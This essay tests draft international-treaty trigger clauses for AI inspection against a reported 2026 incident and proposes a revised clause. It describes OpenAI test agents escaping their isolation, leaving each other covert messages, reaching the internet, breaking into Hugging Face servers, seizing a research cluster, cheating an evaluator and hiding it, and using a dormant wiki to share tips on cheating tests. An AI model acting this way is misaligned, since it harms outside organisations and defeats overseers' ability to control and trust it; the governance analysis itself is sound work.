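> If the secretariat receives credible evidence that an AI system has escaped its developer's controls and entered the computers of at least one outside organisation without permission, the Council shall meet within 7 days. Inspectors shall enter the developer's premises on the 14th day unless two-thirds of the Council votes against it.

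All three leave some of the nine elements blank, as first drafts often do.

### What happened between May and July 2026

Hugging Face is an online platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the platform's systems.

To measure how well several models could attack software, OpenAI gave them weaker safeguards than the versions its customers use. A model that it never meant to release did most of the damage. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave each other messages and get online. Many were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible, and the agents went looking for answers on other organisations' computers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the break-in.

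| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for others | OpenAI's account mentions nobody who noticed |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet despite the restrictions | An OpenAI team saw messages and forbidden internet access in late May |
| 4–5 July | The agents overload an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident | The people in charge of the response did not know about the messages |
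| 8 July | The agents get back online and start a new message board | OpenAI did not yet know |
| 11–13 July | The agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers and spread | Hugging Face, by 16 July at the latest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public, but not whose agents they were |
| 19 July | Agents take control of an OpenAI research cluster; an alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests | OpenAI's security staff |
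| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and discloses its role | Everyone |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full account | Everyone, including about the sighting in late May |

OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data, according to Fortune (2026). It found out that it was responsible for the attack almost by accident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

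The known damage was small relative to the scale of the activity. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. According to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets, apparently related to the tests, and saw no sign of changes to its public models.

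On 21 September, the UN's scientific panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about the incident. Drawing on both companies' disclosures and an independent investigation by METR, the Panel found that no human had directed the individual steps, and that the agents had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and it offered options instead of recommendations. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a local failure could spread across borders.

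The Panel drew the immediate lesson that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel treats a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery and neglects corporate liability.

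OpenAI's findings support both explanations. Cheating by tampering with systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, which suggests a problem with training. But OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring for these tests, and it later found that the monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. A trigger shouldn't require anyone to settle this dispute first, because if a clause covered only "misaligned" systems, a developer could delay inspectors by arguing that its firewall was at fault.

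### Running the clauses through the timeline

The vague clause would have had no clear trigger date. The Council could have met after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, knowing only that the company had found an autonomous AI agent in its systems. The case for using the clause was stronger from 21 July, because OpenAI (2026) called the event "unprecedented". A delegate who opposed inspection could have replied that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and that nobody was hurt. The Council would also have had few details. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president was still avoiding journalists' questions two days after the disclosure.

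Europe already has something similar, since the AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents". Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubted that the Act covered this case. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded in October that it did, but that it may not cover future ones. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", and the law is unclear about how serious an incident has to be. The EU's AI Office later sent OpenAI requests for information because it found the company's voluntary disclosures insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported this on 14 October, 85 days after OpenAI admitted its role, so "without undue delay" could mean three months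 at that pace.

Even with a number in it, the quantified clause gives different results depending on how the Council counts. On 21 July the public knew of one affected organisation, Hugging Face. On 28 July OpenAI said its models had also used four accounts on four other services. If taking over a customer's account counts as access to the service's computers, the total was five and inspectors would have arrived on 11 August. The total would have stayed at one, with no inspection, if the Council counted only break-ins to the services themselves.

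The same clause would have covered a separate incident that summer, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The number of organisations doesn't measure how deeply the agents got into each one, so shallow intrusions into three companies would outrank complete control of one.

The hybrid clause gives the clearest result. Hugging Face's evidence on 16 July would not have met the clause, because a human attacker might have been directing the agent. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July ruled that out. The Council would then have had to meet by 28 July, and inspection would have begun on 4 August unless two-thirds of the Council's members voted against it.

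That is 24 days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and 16 days after OpenAI began stopping the tests, so the inspectors could not have prevented anything. They could have learned about the late-May sighting three weeks before OpenAI published it, and reported on it without the company's approval. OpenAI had sensibly deactivated and encrypted the main model by 28 July, so the inspectors would have had only its records to examine unless the treaty let them run the model again in a secure setting.

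### Casualties, compute and loss of control

Other indicators would have produced very different results.

| Trigger | Did the incident meet it? | Earliest date on public evidence | Did it depend on facts not public on 21 July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: vague | Arguable | 21 July | No |
| B: quantified | Only if accounts count | 28 July | Yes, the four other accounts |
| C: hybrid | Yes | 21 July | No |
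| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No | None | No |
| Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Probably, before the incident began | None | Yes, the compute figure |
| Loss of control, as the UN panel defines it | Yes, on a broad reading | 21 July | Only for dating it to May |

The incident would not have met the casualty threshold, which comes from California's SB 53, even if the threshold had been a single death.

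Of the six triggers, only a compute threshold could have brought inspectors in before May. This conclusion is an inference, because OpenAI describes the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no compute figure. The threshold would have to cover models that developers keep for internal use, since this model was never meant for release. It would also have sent inspectors to every other developer with a model of that size, even if nothing had gone wrong there.

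Under the definition in the Panel's press release, people have lost control of an autonomous system once they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it. Whether the incident qualifies depends on how "or" is read, because OpenAI failed to constrain its agents from 26 May but apparently could stop the tests when it tried to on 19 July. Gomez and colleagues propose a narrower criterion, that a developer cannot confirm its ability to intervene, which the incident might not have met. If somebody had asked OpenAI on 10 July whether it could shut the agents down, it would probably have said yes, but it didn't know that it needed to.

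A treaty would work better with several degrees of loss of control than with a single definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates "deviation" from "bounded" and "strict" loss of control by how severe the effects are and how long they last. States could require a report for the mildest degree and reserve inspection for the other two.

### A false alarm on a German wiki

On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had also written about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents had used it as a message board to share tips on cheating in tests, which Fortune (2026) describes as a hijacking. OpenAI acknowledged the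 next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

This warranted an explanation from OpenAI, but it hardly justified sending foreign inspectors. The quantified clause correctly excludes it, because it involved one site and the threshold is three. The vague clause would probably not apply either, since few governments would call spam on a dormant wiki a serious risk to international security.

The hybrid clause might have triggered an inspection on 18 September, because the agents had used an outside organisation's computers and the clause doesn't specify whose permission they needed. Wikis often let anyone post, but this wiki's owner surely didn't expect thousands of messages from software, and OpenAI said it had not intended its models to behave this way. The Council could have stopped the inspection, but only with a two-thirds vote, even though the case was trivial.

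### The revised hybrid clause

This version, also an illustration, tries to correct the faults that the two incidents exposed.

> 1. If any employee of a developer notices that its AI system has got around limits on its internet access, or used another organisation's computers without that organisation's permission, the developer shall report this to the secretariat within 24 hours. It shall preserve the records and answer the secretariat's questions within 7 days.
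> 2. If an AI system of unknown origin enters an organisation's computers, the secretariat shall ask every registered developer to check its records and reply within 48 hours.
> 3. If an AI system, without a person directing it to, runs commands on another organisation's computers or takes private data from them without that organisation's permission, the Council shall meet within 7 days of the secretariat receiving credible evidence. Inspectors shall enter the developer's premises on the 14th day, and may test the system, unless two-thirds of the Council votes against the inspection.
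> 4. Inspectors shall leave when they confirm that the alarm was false, or that the developer has fixed the fault and the system has run for 90 days without repeating it. Otherwise they shall leave after 180 days unless a majority votes to extend. Days on which the developer refuses access do not count.
> 5. The parties shall review this clause every 12 months and after every inspection.

The first paragraph is new because the most useful evidence existed in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. The deadline starts when any employee notices, because the OpenAI staff who saw the messages were not the people who led the response in July. With this duty in place, the secretariat would have had answers by early June. OpenAI might still have described the event as a minor fault, and the secretariat would have had little reason to doubt it. No such duty currently exists worldwide,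 and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) noted in November that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

Under this version, reports alone never lead to inspection, however many a developer files, because developers would learn to file fewer if a second or third report automatically brought inspectors. In September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and revealed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*).

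The second paragraph covers the five days when Hugging Face knew about the intrusion but the public didn't know whose agents were responsible. If the secretariat had sent its request on 16 July, OpenAI would have had to reply by 18 July, a day before the agents took control of its research cluster. OpenAI might have found the agents in time, although 48 hours is short for a search of that size.

The third paragraph replaces "escaped its developer's controls", which would raise the dispute about causes, with acts that leave traces on the victim's computers. It also specifies whose permission counts. The Hugging Face incident would still lead to an inspection. The wiki posts would require a report but no inspection, because posting messages is neither running commands nor taking private data. The draft includes a right to test the system because OpenAI had deactivated its model.

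The fourth paragraph adds the conditions for standing down, which the first version lacked. The fifth requires a yearly review because agents may soon cause harm in ways that this wording doesn't cover, such as persuading an employee to run the commands for them.

The revised clause performs well on these two incidents partly because they shaped it. A fair test would use many incidents that its drafters had not studied. Even if ten unrelated minor incidents correctly failed to trigger the clause, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%, since a clause with that rate would produce no false alarms in ten such incidents about 5% of the time. The wiki is also a weak test because it involved the same developer as the break-in.

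The Hugging Face incident was also unusually easy to investigate. The victim was a technology company that detected the agents itself, and the developer admitted responsibility within five days of the victim's announcement. The clause would face a much harder test if a developer recognised its own agents and said nothing. Both companies are based in the United States, and no treaty gave anyone else a right to inspect them, so the incident doesn't show whether the US government would have let foreign inspectors into OpenAI.
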